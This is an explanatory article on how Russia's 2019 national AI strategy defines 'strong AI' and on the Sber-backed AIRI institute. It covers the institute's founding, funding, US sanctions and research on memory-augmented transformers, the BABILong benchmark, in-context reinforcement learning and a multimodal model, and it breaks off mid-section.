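# "Strong AI" in Russia's national AI strategy and the AIRI institute

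## The 2019 strategy and its definition of strong AI

Russia's National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence up to 2030 is the state's main planning document for AI. President Vladimir Putin approved it on 10 October 2019 through Decree 490, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation*. Most of its 59 paragraphs deal with ordinary industrial policy, such as data, chips, training, regulation, and the use of AI in factories and hospitals. Three paragraphs mention "universal (strong)" AI, meaning a system that can handle many different tasks and adapt to new conditions as a person does. Paragraph 30 makes creating such a system an aim of basic research. This text remained in force until Putin amended it in February 2024.

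The strategy has limited legal force. The decree required the government to write a federal project called "Artificial Intelligence" (the programme that attaches budget money and targets to the strategy) by 15 December 2019, report to the president every year, and provide money in each draft budget from 2020 to 2030. State programmes and the plans of state-owned companies must also build on the strategy where they involve AI. The rest is a plan, and failing to develop strong AI would break no law. Andrey Neznamov, who co-drafted the strategy, grouped Russia with China and France in *Правовые аспекты реализации Национальной стратегии развития искусственного интеллекта до 2030 года* (2019), as countries where strategic plans play the main part and directly binding rules have minimal "weight". He added that the definition of AI holds only for the purposes of the strategy.

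Neznamov worked for Sberbank, now called Sber. It was Russia's biggest bank, 52% state-owned, and its chief executive, German Gref, had begun calling it an "artificial intelligence company" (Nocetti 2020, *The Outsider*). Sberbank later backed AIRI, the Moscow institute that took up the same goal. Putin first told the government to deliver a strategy by 25 February 2019 (Bendett 2019, *Putin Orders Up a National AI Strategy*). On 27 February he issued a new order with a deadline of 15 June (Bendett 2019, *Russia Racing to Complete National AI Strategy by June 15*). In May he ordered Sberbank to pull together the ideas then in circulation (Bendett 2019, *Sneak Preview*).

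According to Igor Kalyaev's *Искусственный интеллект* (2019), the communications ministry and Sberbank presented a draft to Putin on 30 May. Kalyaev, a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, chaired a state council on research priorities in AI and computing. TASS's *AI research requires additional funding, says Putin* (2019) reports that at that day's meeting Putin called for "completely new fundamental groundwork", including operating principles for AI modelled on the human brain. Gref, Sberbank's chief executive, later co-chaired the government's AI subcommittee with the economic development minister, according to a ministry notice translated in CSET's *Development of Artificial Intelligence*, so the bank helped supervise the goal it had drafted.

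### Two meanings of "strong AI"

The American philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" in 1980 for the claim that a computer running the right program would literally have a mind and understand things. He thought this claim was false. In his best-known argument, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. He uses it to answer written questions from people outside so well that they take him for a Chinese speaker, yet he understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer also only follows rules for manipulating symbols, so it understands nothing either, no matter how capable it is.

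The other meaning concerns only capability. In this sense, strong AI can do the full range of things people can do, regardless of what goes on inside it. According to *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist Nils Nilsson used the term this way, as a synonym for human-level AI. The more common name today is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, recounts that Shane Legg suggested that name in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, unaware that Gubrud had already used it.

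Russia's strategy uses "strong" in the capability sense. The Russian text, *О развитии искусственного интеллекта в Российской Федерации* (2019), uses the term *универсальный (сильный) искусственный интеллект*, literally "universal (strong) artificial intelligence". English readers can easily miss this wording because CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, translates it as "artificial general intelligence". That is a fair equivalent, but the abbreviation AGI and its English-language history are not in the decree. The strategy uses "universal" for AI measured against a person, whereas Legg and Marcus Hutter have written of "universal intelligence" as something broader than human intelligence.

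### What paragraphs 5 and 9 say

Paragraph 5 defines AI in general as a set of technological solutions that can imitate human cognitive functions and that achieve, on specific tasks, results at least comparable to those of human intellectual work. It then lists AI technologies: computer vision, language processing, speech recognition and synthesis, decision support and, last, "prospective AI techniques". Strong AI enters here, as one purpose of that last category. Prospective techniques are methods aimed at fundamentally new products, "including" for the development of strong AI, and the paragraph names these:

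- autonomous solution of various tasks;
- automatic design of physical objects, as when a program works out the shape of a bracket from the load it must bear;
- automatic machine learning, in which software chooses and tunes the learning method that an engineer would otherwise pick;
- algorithms that learn from partly labelled data or from very little data;
- information processing on new types of computing systems;
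- interpretable data processing, whose workings a person can follow (the CSET translation has "interpretive", which loses the sense);
- "other techniques".

Several of these were active, ordinary research fields in 2019. A hospital laboratory that trained an image classifier on a few dozen labelled scans could truthfully have called its work a prospective technique without trying to build anything like a general intelligence. The category is so wide that we can infer little from its funding about how much was spent on strong AI.

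The strategy defines strong AI in paragraph 9. Machine learning, as the strategy describes it, produces weak AI, meaning systems "only able to solve highly specialized problems". Strong AI would be able, like a person, to solve various tasks, think, interact and adapt to changing conditions. The paragraph describes its creation as a complex problem spanning the natural sciences, engineering, the social sciences and the humanities. It also includes a warning that solving this problem may bring negative consequences as well as benefits, because of the social and technological changes that accompany AI. The strategy has a general principle of security and provides for forecasting studies on social and ethical questions, but it contains no measure specific to strong AI.

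An observer could in principle check three of the four abilities. The exception is "to think", because Searle disputed that a machine that does everything else also thinks. For the other three, the definition doesn't specify how many tasks a system must do, how well, or compared with which people. Later definitions of AGI do set a threshold. One that is common in expert surveys requires a system to do most human professions as well as a typical person, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). That review traces much of the disagreement over when AGI will arrive to differences of definition. In November 2020, Sberbank set a much higher bar than "like a person", describing AGI as something that would solve a wide pool of problems better than experts in those fields, as PLUSworld (2020) reported.

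Russian scientists did not agree on the term either. Kalyaev took strong AI to mean a computer analogue of the human brain and doubted that anyone would ever build one, partly because of the computing power and electricity it would need. Simulating one second of activity in 1% of a brain took about four minutes on Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer that performed some 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second and drew 16 megawatts. Simulating a whole brain in real time would therefore require a machine at least a thousand times faster. With the technology of the time, that machine would use about 15 gigawatts, compared with 20 watts for a brain.

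The calculation is reasonable as a rough estimate, but it is relevant to the strategy's goal only if strong AI must be a simulated brain, which paragraph 9 does not require. Systems can become broadly capable in other ways. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compared language models, which are not brain simulations, with a well-educated adult in ten cognitive domains. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both models are now old. Kalyaev also objected that even a perfect hardware copy of the brain would remain a "heap of iron" without some further ingredient, perhaps a soul. This objection concerns whether such a copy would have a mind, a question close to Searle's subject, and no test of capability could settle it.

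### The research priorities in paragraph 30

Paragraph 30 directs basic research towards fundamentally new results, "including" strong AI, and towards the strategy's other objectives, among which it names three priorities.

One is the algorithmic imitation of biological decision-making systems, including collective ones such as a bee swarm or an anthill. An ant that finds food leaves a scent trail on the way home. Ants on a shorter route come and go more often, so its scent grows stronger and draws more ants. Soon the colony is using the shorter route, although no single ant has compared the two. Programmers use the same method to plan delivery rounds. Kalyaev also used ants to explain how very limited parts can produce complex behaviour together.

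Another priority is autonomous self-learning and the adaptability of algorithms to new tasks. For example, if a warehouse robot that has learned to stack boxes has to stack sacks, engineers today might collect new data and retrain it. An adaptive system would work out a new grip from its own first failures.

The remaining one covers autonomously breaking down difficult tasks, and searching for and synthesising solutions. For example, a program told to organise a conference would have to work out for itself that it needs a venue, a budget and invitations, that the venue must be booked before the invitations are sent, and that the separate answers must fit together.

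All three are sensible topics for anyone interested in general-purpose AI, but the paragraph links them to strong AI more loosely than summaries suggest. The priorities belong to the strategy's "other" objectives and are listed alongside strong AI in the same sentence. The text doesn't present them as steps towards strong AI or explain, for example, how a better model of an anthill would help a machine think more like a person.

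### A goal without a measure

Under paragraph 31, continuous state support for basic research must secure Russia's leadership in creating and using prospective techniques. Funding is to come mainly through existing mechanisms, so the strategy created no new fund or laboratory for this purpose.

Paragraph 33 then lists what should have grown significantly by 2024: the number and citation of Russian AI articles in leading international journals, the number of registered results such as patents, and the number of applied solutions in practical use that draw on those results. A country could do well on all of these without any progress towards strong AI, for instance by publishing more on medical imaging, while a real advance in adaptive learning might barely change the count. The strategy sets separate targets for 2024 and 2030 for software, data, hardware, personnel and regulation, but research,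 which includes strong AI, has targets only for 2024.

An earlier draft may have gone further. The version that Kalyaev read in mid-2019 called for 10% of large and medium-sized companies and state bodies to use AI by 2024, and 20% by 2030. It also set a target for narrow systems to match or exceed the human level in vision, language and speech. Kalyaev objected that the draft gave no criteria for this comparison, and that people differ. He also complained that its definition of AI was so loose that officials could meet the targets by counting washing machines. The final text has a tighter definition, which would probably exclude washing machines, and omits both the percentages and the human-level target. Paragraph 56 left target values to a later government action plan.

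*Искусственный интеллект* (Tarasenko, 2019), a presentation by a deputy minister of economic development from the same month as the decree, set a goal for Russia to reach the world's top ten by number of AI papers by 2024, up from 29th place in 2018, and the top five by number of papers on AGI. It gave no starting rank for AGI papers. The AGI target is the closest the early documents come to an indicator for strong AI, and it is based on publication counts. The slides also list "Narrow AGI" as a stage of research, which is a contradiction in terms by the strategy's own definitions.

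*Слабый vs Сильный искусственный интеллект* (Raikov, 2020) treated strong AI as different in kind from ordinary AI and proposed approaching it through topology and analogies with quantum physics. A count of AGI papers would give an article like this the same weight as a working program.

Outside analysts were unimpressed, mostly for reasons that went beyond strong AI. In October 2019, CSET called the metrics for judging progress vague and found no concrete deadlines, budget or enforcement mechanisms. It could not tell whether the money had been secured. That doubt was reasonable, because the published figures varied. In May 2019 a deputy prime minister had spoken of about $1.3 billion over six years for the federal project. Tarasenko's slides listed 111 billion roubles across eight blocks of work, none of them specifically for strong AI. Writing for Carnegie in 2020, Nikolai Markotkin and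 Elena Chernenko reported a proposed federal project of 120 billion roubles and a separate road map of 244 billion through 2024. Sberbank was to supply 112 billion of the road map's funding and the federal budget 91 billion. They saw "some confusion" over the instruments and thought Russian leadership in AI unlikely, given the country's lag and its small venture capital market. Nocetti wrote that the decree increased the budget from $1.3 billion to $6.1 billion, but the decree contains no budget figure.

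There is a case for leaving strong AI without a target, since there was no agreed way to measure progress towards it in 2019. Google DeepMind proposed its "Levels of AGI" only in 2023, and in 2026 *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* still describes the lack of empirical grounding as an obstacle for policymakers. A number set in 2019 would have been arbitrary, and officials would have found something to count towards it. Basic research also tends to produce useful results in areas its sponsors did not name, and paragraph 59 provides for revising the strategy every three years as the field develops.

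This is a better defense of having no end point than of having no intermediate milestones. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* argues that, in general, a goal of this sort should lead to clear subgoals and come with a clear metric. Paragraph 30 already contained possible subgoals. Adaptation to new tasks can be measured by counting how many attempts a program needs before it can do an unfamiliar task, and checking whether that number falls from one year to the next. Researchers were running public tests of learning from a handful of examples well before October 2019, and the strategy could have used one.

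## State research centres and the founding of AIRI

The strategy gave strong AI no budget or laboratory, but the field gained some of both within two years. The government funded research centres at universities and institutes through the federal project, and Sber founded AIRI.

### The first six centres

Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko opened a competition for AI research centres in July 2021, with 5.4 billion roubles of government money to give out. It covered 14 areas, from tools for verifying AI systems to uses in medicine, cities and agriculture, according to Skoltech's *Russian government announces competitive selection of AI research centers* (2021). Thirty-six institutions applied and six won:

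- HSE University;
- Skoltech, the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology;
- Innopolis University;
- ITMO University;
- the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT);
- the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences.

Each of the six centres could receive up to 1 billion roubles, then about $14 million, through 2024. Money from outside the budget was to bring the total to 7 billion, according to ICT.Moscow's *Six AI Research Centers in Russia Chosen for Grants of $14 Million* (2021). Earlier plans had put the whole federal project at 111 or 120 billion roubles. The centres were to get about a twentieth of that, although the government may well have spent less on the project than planned.

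The key condition for a grant was an industrial partner, as ITMO University's outlet, ITMO News, explained in 2021. That probably pulled the centres towards applied work, since an oil company, for example, has particular problems it wants solved. Skoltech's centre set out to help managers reduce carbon emissions, for example by combining satellite and ground data to monitor greenhouse gases. Its announcement did not mention strong AI (Skoltech, 2021). The Institute for System Programming worked on trustworthy AI. HSE came closer to the strategy's research priorities. HSE University's *About the Centre* lists basic research topics including transfer learning (reusing what a model learned on one task for another) and lifelong learning (having a model keep acquiring new skills). HSE's centre later added creating conditions for strong AI to its aims.

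### ITMO's "Strong AI in Industry"

ITMO included strong AI in its centre's name. At the launch in 2021, the university described strong AI as AI that matches the creative work of a professional, such as a designer, engineer, technologist or manager. The strategy defines strong AI mainly by the range of tasks a system can do, whereas ITMO's description is about the level of skill, which a system could reach within a single profession. A program that lays out an Arctic port as well as an experienced engineer would be strong AI by ITMO's description, but weak AI under the strategy's definition if it couldn't also draft a contract or plan a school timetable.

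The centre's first projects were of this kind. It planned two systems with the oil company Gazprom Neft. One would help decide in what order to develop a deposit and where to put the facilities, and the other would automatically design structures in the Arctic. Its later products include an algorithm for turning medicines into pills and a method for finding anomalies in magnetic scans of pipelines. In *Об основных направлениях развития технологий искусственного интеллекта как инструмента научных исследований* (2025), Evgeny Osadchuk also lists software that counts windows and advertisements on buildings, and generative models that calculate the properties of an oil reservoir about ten times faster. Osadchuk works for Digital Economy, a non-profit organisation that helped revise the strategy. In the same article, he calls strong AI an ideal that is so far unattainable.

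FEDOT, an open-source tool from the ITMO group behind the centre, has a better claim to generality. It automatically assembles and tunes chains of machine-learning models, and people have used it for problems as different as predicting floods and classifying wines, according to ITMO News' *FEDOT and new members of the AI family*. Even so, a person has to pose each problem and supply the data, and the result is another specialised model.

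None of these products meets the strategy's definition of strong AI, but they fit its wider category of prospective AI techniques, which explicitly includes automatic machine learning and the automatic design of physical objects.

Since winning a second federal grant in 2025, the centre has worked on automating the development of multi-agent systems, in which several programs with their own strategies interact. ITMO News suggested that collective behaviour among such agents may help researchers reach versatility, contextual understanding and self-improvement. Systems with those abilities would be much closer to the strategy's definition of strong AI, but they remain a hope for the future. Alexander Boukhanovsky, who heads the centre, said more modestly that its main objective is to "create strong AI technologies that will help us manufacture specialized AI systems", the kind the strategy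 calls weak AI.

### Sber's institute

Sber had announced plans for its own AI institute before the state competition began. On 3 December 2020, at the bank's AI Journey conference, German Gref said that the bank would soon open the institute with Russian and foreign scientists. TASS quoted him as saying that the institute's main mission was "to provide an interdisciplinary approach to research to create general artificial intelligence". The bank planned to open it in Moscow in January 2021 and to begin with academic work that combined basic research with possible applications.

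Sber already had a commercial interest in AI. Gref said that every 15 roubles invested in data science teams brought the bank more than 100 roubles of additional income, according to East-West Digital News' *Sber to launch international AI research institute in Russia*. That return came from existing, specialised systems, so it is weak evidence of what AGI research might earn.

AIRI's registration number contains the codes for Moscow and 2020, so the legal entity existed before the planned opening. AIRI treats 2021 as its first year of work, and by that November it was ready to present initial results at AI Journey. It is an autonomous non-profit organisation, a Russian legal form without members or shareholders. OpenSanctions, a database of sanctioned people and organisations, labels it a state-owned enterprise.

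AIRI's funding is harder to establish than that of the state centres, whose grant ceilings were published. Sber backs the institute, but AIRI's 2024 annual report has no section on finances, so outsiders can't work out from it how much the bank spends on AIRI or on research more generally.

Maxim Eremenko and Leonid Zhukov each served as AIRI's general director before Ivan Oseledets, who held the post by 2024. Oseledets also leads the institute's computational intelligence group and is dean of the Faculty of Artificial Intelligence at Moscow State University, according to Startup Village's *Ivan Oseledets*.

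The best-known researcher involved at the start was Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist then based in Switzerland. His team developed some of the neural networks that made modern speech and handwriting recognition possible. He has said since his teens that he wants to build a self-improving AI smarter than himself and then retire, so Gref's goal was familiar to him. Sber invited him to be honorary director of science. By November 2021 his title was chief scientific advisor, according to Financial IT's *Artificial Intelligence Journey, Sber’s International AI/DS Conference, Opens* (2021).

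It is unclear whether or when Schmidhuber stopped advising AIRI and, if he did, whether Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was the reason. AIRI's 2024 report doesn't list him among its managers or heads of research groups, but an outside adviser might not appear there. He became director of the AI Initiative at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, in autumn 2021, before the invasion, but that doesn't establish that he stopped advising AIRI.

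### Does AGI need an account of consciousness?

Sber's programme also involved philosophers. David Dubrovsky, of the Russian Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, credited the bank with the leading role in Russian AGI research in *Задача создания Общего искусственного интеллекта и проблема сознания* (2021). He wrote that it had used its own money to build a powerful research team and computing infrastructure, and had set up expert councils to discuss AGI. Dubrovsky took part in the discussions of Sberbank's AGI project, so his praise is a participant's view. He argued there with specialists who saw no use in studying consciousness, and his article continues that argument.

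Dubrovsky thinks Russia lags so far behind its main competitors that it is pointless to chase them along established lines, and he wants a breakthrough in method. The established approach, which he traces to the British mathematician Alan Turing, treats intelligence purely as the performance of functions and sets consciousness aside. Dubrovsky accepts that this approach produced computing and narrow AI, but he doubts that improving it will be enough for AGI.

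His alternative starts from human intelligence, the most general kind we know. People do their distinctive thinking in conscious states, which he calls "subjective reality". He argues that such states first evolved in animals that moved in a changing environment. They let an animal try out an action mentally before taking it, and later made abstraction and planning possible. This enabled animals to form new skills and adapt to changed surroundings, which is also the main thing AGI needs to do.

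Dubrovsky then argues that every conscious state represents both an object and the person's own state, and that each representation corrects the other. Someone carrying a full cup across a room watches the cup, notices an unsteady hand, and adjusts to both at once. A robot may have one system for tracking objects and another for detecting its own faults, but he says the two are in effect separate. He concludes that philosophers should analyse how conscious thought works, so that engineers can build functional counterparts of it into AGI.

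His claim is about how to do the research, and he does not say that the machine must be conscious. He allows that counterparts of conscious processes could in theory work without any subjective experience, provided that researchers first identify and describe them properly.

One could reply that the strategy requires only capabilities, since nothing in paragraph 9 calls for an inner life unless one reads that into the word "think". Dubrovsky quotes a version of this reply from *Сильный искусственный интеллект* (2021), a book on AGI by Sber's Alexander Vedyakhin and colleagues. They point out that AI reached superhuman performance on narrow tasks without human qualities such as consciousness, so making its methods more general need not require them either. Dubrovsky answers that they also expect AGI to have introspection, an image of itself and something like curiosity. He says that these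 are features of conscious thought and that the book describes them too abstractly for anyone to build.

That is a fair criticism of the book, but it doesn't establish his larger argument. Even if evolution made animals adaptable through consciousness, engineers may find another way to make machines adaptable. Language models have since become far more general through training on huge amounts of data, without anyone first developing a theory of conscious experience. His weakest claim is that an agent must understand how information and mental states cause things, and that this requires solving the "hard problem" of how physical processes relate to subjective experience. People can understand that a warning made someone stop without having solved that problem.

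His point about self-monitoring is more useful, because engineers could test it. They could build one robot in which perception and self-monitoring continually correct each other, and another in which the two run separately. They could then compare how quickly each robot adapts to a damaged wheel or an unfamiliar floor. Dubrovsky does not propose such an experiment, and he describes his suggestions as an outline that needs further work.

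### AIRI by 2026

AIRI doubled in size in 2024 to more than 200 people, and its website now lists 266 employees and 36 research groups. The annual report lists 221 publications for 2024, 90 of them at conferences ranked A or A*, the top grades in a widely used ranking of computer science conferences. The website lists 236 publications for "the last year". AI Alliance Russia's *Sberbank Summarized the Company's Research Activities in 2025* (2026) gives a figure of 440 papers for 2025, but this covers Sber and AIRI together, so it doesn't show how much AIRI's own output grew.

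AIRI's mission has changed since Gref's announcement and is now to create "universal AI systems that solve real-world problems". "Universal" is the strategy's word for strong AI, but the plural "systems" and the emphasis on practical problems make this aim easier to meet than creating general artificial intelligence. On its website, AIRI describes a path towards "more and more universal" systems, which allows for gradual progress.

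The institute hasn't dropped AGI, however. In the 2024 report, Oseledets wrote that AIRI and its partners were bringing it closer, and that the institute had focused that year on "applied AGI". Under this approach, research needs a customer and a preliminary analysis of the business benefit, as well as publications in leading venues. The report's main result in applied AGI, "AGI Med", consists of a medical assistant for patients and a model that helps radiologists read scans. Both may be valuable, but "AGI" here is a programme's name, and a medical assistant is not AGI in the usual sense.

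### US sanctions

On 23 August 2024 the United States put AIRI on its list of Specially Designated Nationals, which generally prohibits Americans from dealing with those on it. The listing was part of an action against nearly 400 targets over Russia's war in Ukraine. The U.S. Treasury's *As Russia Feels Effects of Multilateral Sanctions Campaign, Treasury Takes Further Action* states that the legal ground was operating in Russia's technology sector, and that AIRI conducts AI research and "has developed neural networks related to unmanned vehicles".

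The Treasury didn't cite AIRI's work on AGI or say which neural networks it meant. It also didn't include the institute in the separate group it sanctioned for operating in the defence sector. AIRI's report for 2024 includes research on detecting objects with lidar, a laser-based sensor, for driverless transport and warehouse robots. The Treasury may have had this kind of work in mind, but its short entry doesn't show whether AIRI's research had a military user. The same release describes MIPT, which hosts one of the six state centres, as already under US sanctions.

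The listing did not immediately keep AIRI out of major conferences. AIRI reported 17 papers accepted in 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference whose foundation is subject to US law. NeurIPS made the rules explicit in March 2026 by tying submissions to sanctions compliance, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The rules cover AIRI's researchers. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* explains that peer review and publishing count as services, which the foundation may not provide to listed organisations or anyone it reasonably believes to be affiliated with them.

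ICLR, another conference, reportedly went further in April 2026 and withdrew a paper it had already accepted. Machine Heart's *ICLR Retracts Oral Acceptance Over Sanctions*, which relies on a social-media post, gives the authors' institution as RAIRI, a separate state institute that the Treasury sanctioned on the same day as AIRI. The NeurIPS rule alone closes off a conference that accounted for nearly a fifth of AIRI's A and A* papers in 2024.

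## AIRI's research on general-purpose AI

Strong AI was still AIRI's stated goal in 2023. In AIRI's *Annual report* for that year, Oseledets named Skoltech, HSE, MIPT, ITMO and other active Russian teams, and called AIRI "unique in its primary goal of creating and developing strong artificial intelligence". He believed the technology had reached the necessary level. The objective for the coming years was multimodal, multi-agent systems, in which several programs work together and handle images or sound as well as text.

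AIRI's *Annual report* for 2024 divides "applied AGI" into five areas: computing and data, multimodality, agency, embodiment (robots and their software) and world models (knowledge, forecasting and causality). Each of the year's 16 "major results" has at least one of these labels, but AIRI applies them broadly. It labels its work on image editing, which includes a model for transferring hairstyles between photographs, as "agency", and its recommender systems for online shops as "world model". The labels therefore can't show how much of the research aims at general AI.

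By a rough count, five of the 16 results concern memory, adaptation to new tasks, or agents that plan and move. Most of the others apply AI to a particular field, such as drug molecules or brain recordings, or make existing models cheaper to train. The applied work can be good science. The Russian edition of the 2023 report describes DNA language models that were downloaded 15,883 times that year, and software that detects defects in solar cells and passed an industrial trial at the manufacturer Hevel. In October 2025, the two papers on AIRI's home page were about oil reservoirs and recommender systems.

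### Memory for long texts

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Nearly all such models are transformers, neural networks in which "attention" lets each token draw on information from the others. The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can process at once. Long windows take a lot of computation because attention compares every pair of tokens, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons.

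In *Recurrent Memory Transformer* (2022), Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev proposed reading a text in segments and passing a small memory from each segment to the next. Bulatov worked at MIPT, and the other two at both MIPT and AIRI. The memory consists of extra tokens that don't represent words, where the model can store information. Burtsev and colleagues introduced these tokens in 2020, according to *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026), before AIRI was founded.

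If X<sub>t</sub> is segment number t and M<sub>t</sub> is the memory that arrives with it, the model works as follows:

1. It places a copy of the memory on each side of the segment, giving the input [M<sub>t</sub>, X<sub>t</sub>, M<sub>t</sub>].
2. It processes this input like any other text. The tokens of the segment can draw on the first copy, which holds information from earlier segments.
3. The last copy can draw on the whole segment, so its output, W<sub>t</sub>, is the updated memory.
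4. The next segment starts with M<sub>t+1</sub> = W<sub>t</sub>.

The model needs two copies of the memory because, in a transformer that generates text, a token has access only to what precedes it. The segment can use the copy at its start, and the copy at its end can collect information from the segment. The model learns what to keep in memory during training, which uses errors in later segments to adjust how the model writes to memory in earlier ones.

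For a text of 1,000,000 tokens, full attention compares 1,000,000 × 1,000,000 pairs of tokens, or 10<sup>12</sup>. Splitting the text into segments of 512 tokens gives about 1,953 segments with 512 × 512 = 262,144 pairs each. The total is about 5 × 10<sup>8</sup> pairs, some 2,000 times fewer.

Total computation falls by less, because a transformer also processes each token separately, and splitting the text into segments doesn't reduce that work. In *Scaling Transformer to 1M tokens and beyond with RMT*, Bulatov, Kuratov and colleagues (2023) estimated that for a text of about 2 million tokens, a model with 175 billion parameters would need 29 times fewer operations, and a very small one 295 times fewer.

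The first experiments were modest. In one, the model had to copy a string that it received in segments. As the number of segments grew, the new design still copied perfectly, while Transformer-XL, an earlier design that stores past internal states, got worse until it did no better than a model without memory. Transformer-XL did better than the new design on a lookup task with five segments. The two predicted ordinary text about equally well, but the new design needed less memory.

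The 2023 paper tested much longer inputs. The team added ten memory tokens to BERT, an older Google model, trained it on up to seven segments and then ran it on 4,096 segments, or about 2 million tokens. They placed a fact such as "Daniel went back to the hallway" in unrelated prose and put a question about Daniel at the end. The model still performed well, though less so when the answer depended on two facts.

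### BABILong

*BABILong* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2024) turned this kind of test into a public benchmark. Four of its seven authors gave AIRI as an affiliation. Both funding channels set up after the strategy supported the work. Sber's device subsidiary supplied computing power, and part of the money came through MIPT from a government grant for research centres.

BABILong takes 20 kinds of simple puzzle from an older collection, bAbI, and scatters their sentences through real books. One sentence might say that Mary picked up the milk and another, a hundred pages later, that she went to the hallway. The model then has to work out where the milk is. A program generates the puzzles, so the text can be of any length and a model can't have memorised the answers.

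The team treated 85% accuracy as satisfactory. On questions that needed one fact, most models reached this level only in texts of up to about 4,000 tokens. GPT-4 reached it up to 16,000 tokens, out of a context window of 128,000, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and the largest Qwen 2.5 model reached it up to 64,000. On questions that needed two facts from a longer text, every general-purpose model scored below 85%. Overall, popular models made effective use of only 10–20% of their context windows.

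Retrieval, in which a search tool first picks out relevant passages for the model, reached about 60% accuracy on one-fact questions and did worse than guessing on harder ones. A search for the milk finds the sentence in which Mary picks it up but easily misses the one about the hallway, which doesn't mention milk.

Much smaller models did far better after training on the puzzles. The team gave GPT-2, a 2019 model with 137 million parameters, a recurrent memory and trained it on texts of up to 16,000 tokens. The model could then answer questions that depended on a single fact in texts of more than 10 million tokens. A variant with a larger, associative memory reached 50 million tokens, about the length of several hundred novels and a record for a single model at the time.

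This comparison favors the small models because each was trained on one kind of puzzle, whereas GPT-4 received only instructions and a few examples. The puzzles also use few names and objects, so a trained model can quickly learn which words mark a relevant sentence, as Kuratov and colleagues acknowledge. Accuracy on texts longer than those used in training varied between training runs.

The design is also limited because a memory of fixed size has to drop most of a long text before the question arrives. This works if the model has trained on the kind of question it will get, but a lawyer might ask about any clause of a contract. The 50-million-token result is strong evidence that a trained memory can retain a fact across a very long text, but only weak evidence that the model can understand long documents.

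Other researchers have used BABILong as a benchmark. *ATLAS* (2025) used it to compare two newer memory designs, its own and Titans. It reported accuracy above 80% at 10 million tokens for its own design, while Titans' accuracy declined at that length. *Text or Pixels?* (2025) reports a score of 91% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but on a version with only about 1,000 tokens, which hardly tests memory.

Its main finding, that models use much less of a text than they accept, has also held up in newer tests. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96% of tasks when the description of its working environment was short and 14.7% when it was longest. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 remained accurate through about 16 steps of deduction and then declined, well before its context window was full. The best models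 now fail on long chains of reasoning, however, rather than on using two facts from a book, as models did in 2024.

AIRI has since worked on making its design faster. Segments have to be processed one after another, which leaves graphics chips idle. *Diagonal Batching Unlocks Parallelism in Recurrent Memory Transformers for Long Contexts* (2025), which Kuratov and Oseledets co-wrote, changes the order of the computation. In the associative variant, each layer of the network keeps its own memory, so the first layer can start on the second segment while the second layer processes the first. The team tested this on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta.

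*GradMem* (2026) changes how information gets into memory. It fills the memory tokens by gradient descent, the step-by-step error correction that normally happens only in training. The experiments compare this method with the recurrent design on small models, again including GPT-2.

AIRI also tested Sber's GigaChat models on BABILong and a Russian version of it, which gave Sber specific information about its own product. Fine-tuning on instructions worked well for texts under 16,000 tokens but not for long ones.

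### Learning new tasks from experience

Long memory also matters for agents, because an agent's context can include its past attempts. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A new task usually requires more training. In-context reinforcement learning aims to avoid this extra training by keeping the weights fixed. The model improves because each attempt and its reward become part of the input for the next attempt.

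One way to build such a model is to record ordinary agents as they learn many different tasks, from their first random moves to skilled play, and train a transformer to predict each action from everything before it. Because the recorded agents get better over time, the transformer must reproduce their improvement to predict their actions well. On an unfamiliar task, it should start badly and improve as its own attempts fill the context.

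Of all AIRI's research, this comes closest to the strategy's priority of self-learning and adaptability to new tasks.

The method needs many tasks, so AIRI's Adaptive Agents group built XLand-MiniGrid, an open collection of small, abstract grid worlds with millions of distinct tasks. An agent might have to discover by trial and error that a certain object opens a certain door, then learn a different rule in the next task. The paper describing XLand-MiniGrid appeared at NeurIPS in 2024, and AIRI says researchers at Google DeepMind, among others, have endorsed the software.

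The main practical gain is speed, because the simulated worlds run on graphics chips alongside the model. AIRI describes this as a tenfold speedup that cuts the time from "weeks to minutes". Both claims can't be true of the same job, because a tenth of a week is almost 17 hours. Either speedup would help a university laboratory with little computing power.

The group then used these worlds to make XLand-100B, which AIRI calls the largest dataset in the field. AIRI says current methods are generally ineffective on the problems in the dataset, and presents this as a reason to use it as a benchmark. That is sensible, since a test that every method passes doesn't help researchers. But as of 2024, the line of research closest to the strategy's definition of strong AI had produced a good way to measure adaptation and no agent that adapted well across these tasks. Even if an agent did, it would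 still be unclear whether its skill with coloured squares would carry over to a warehouse or an office.

### Images, instructions and robots

OmniFusion, which AIRI presented in 2023 as Russia's first multimodal dialogue model, answers questions about pictures. Systems of this type usually join two existing networks, an image encoder and a language model. The encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers that represent its contents. The language model works with lists of a different size and meaning, so a small network called an adapter converts the encoder's lists into ones it can use. The converted picture enters the language model as extra tokens next to the words of the question.

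AIRI trained the model in two stages. The first used a large set of multimodal data to align the image features with the language model, so that a picture of a dog, for example, would produce a representation close to that of text about a dog. The second fine-tuned the model on particular tasks. AIRI built one version on Sber's GigaChat-7B and another, for open release, on Mistral-7B from the French company Mistral.

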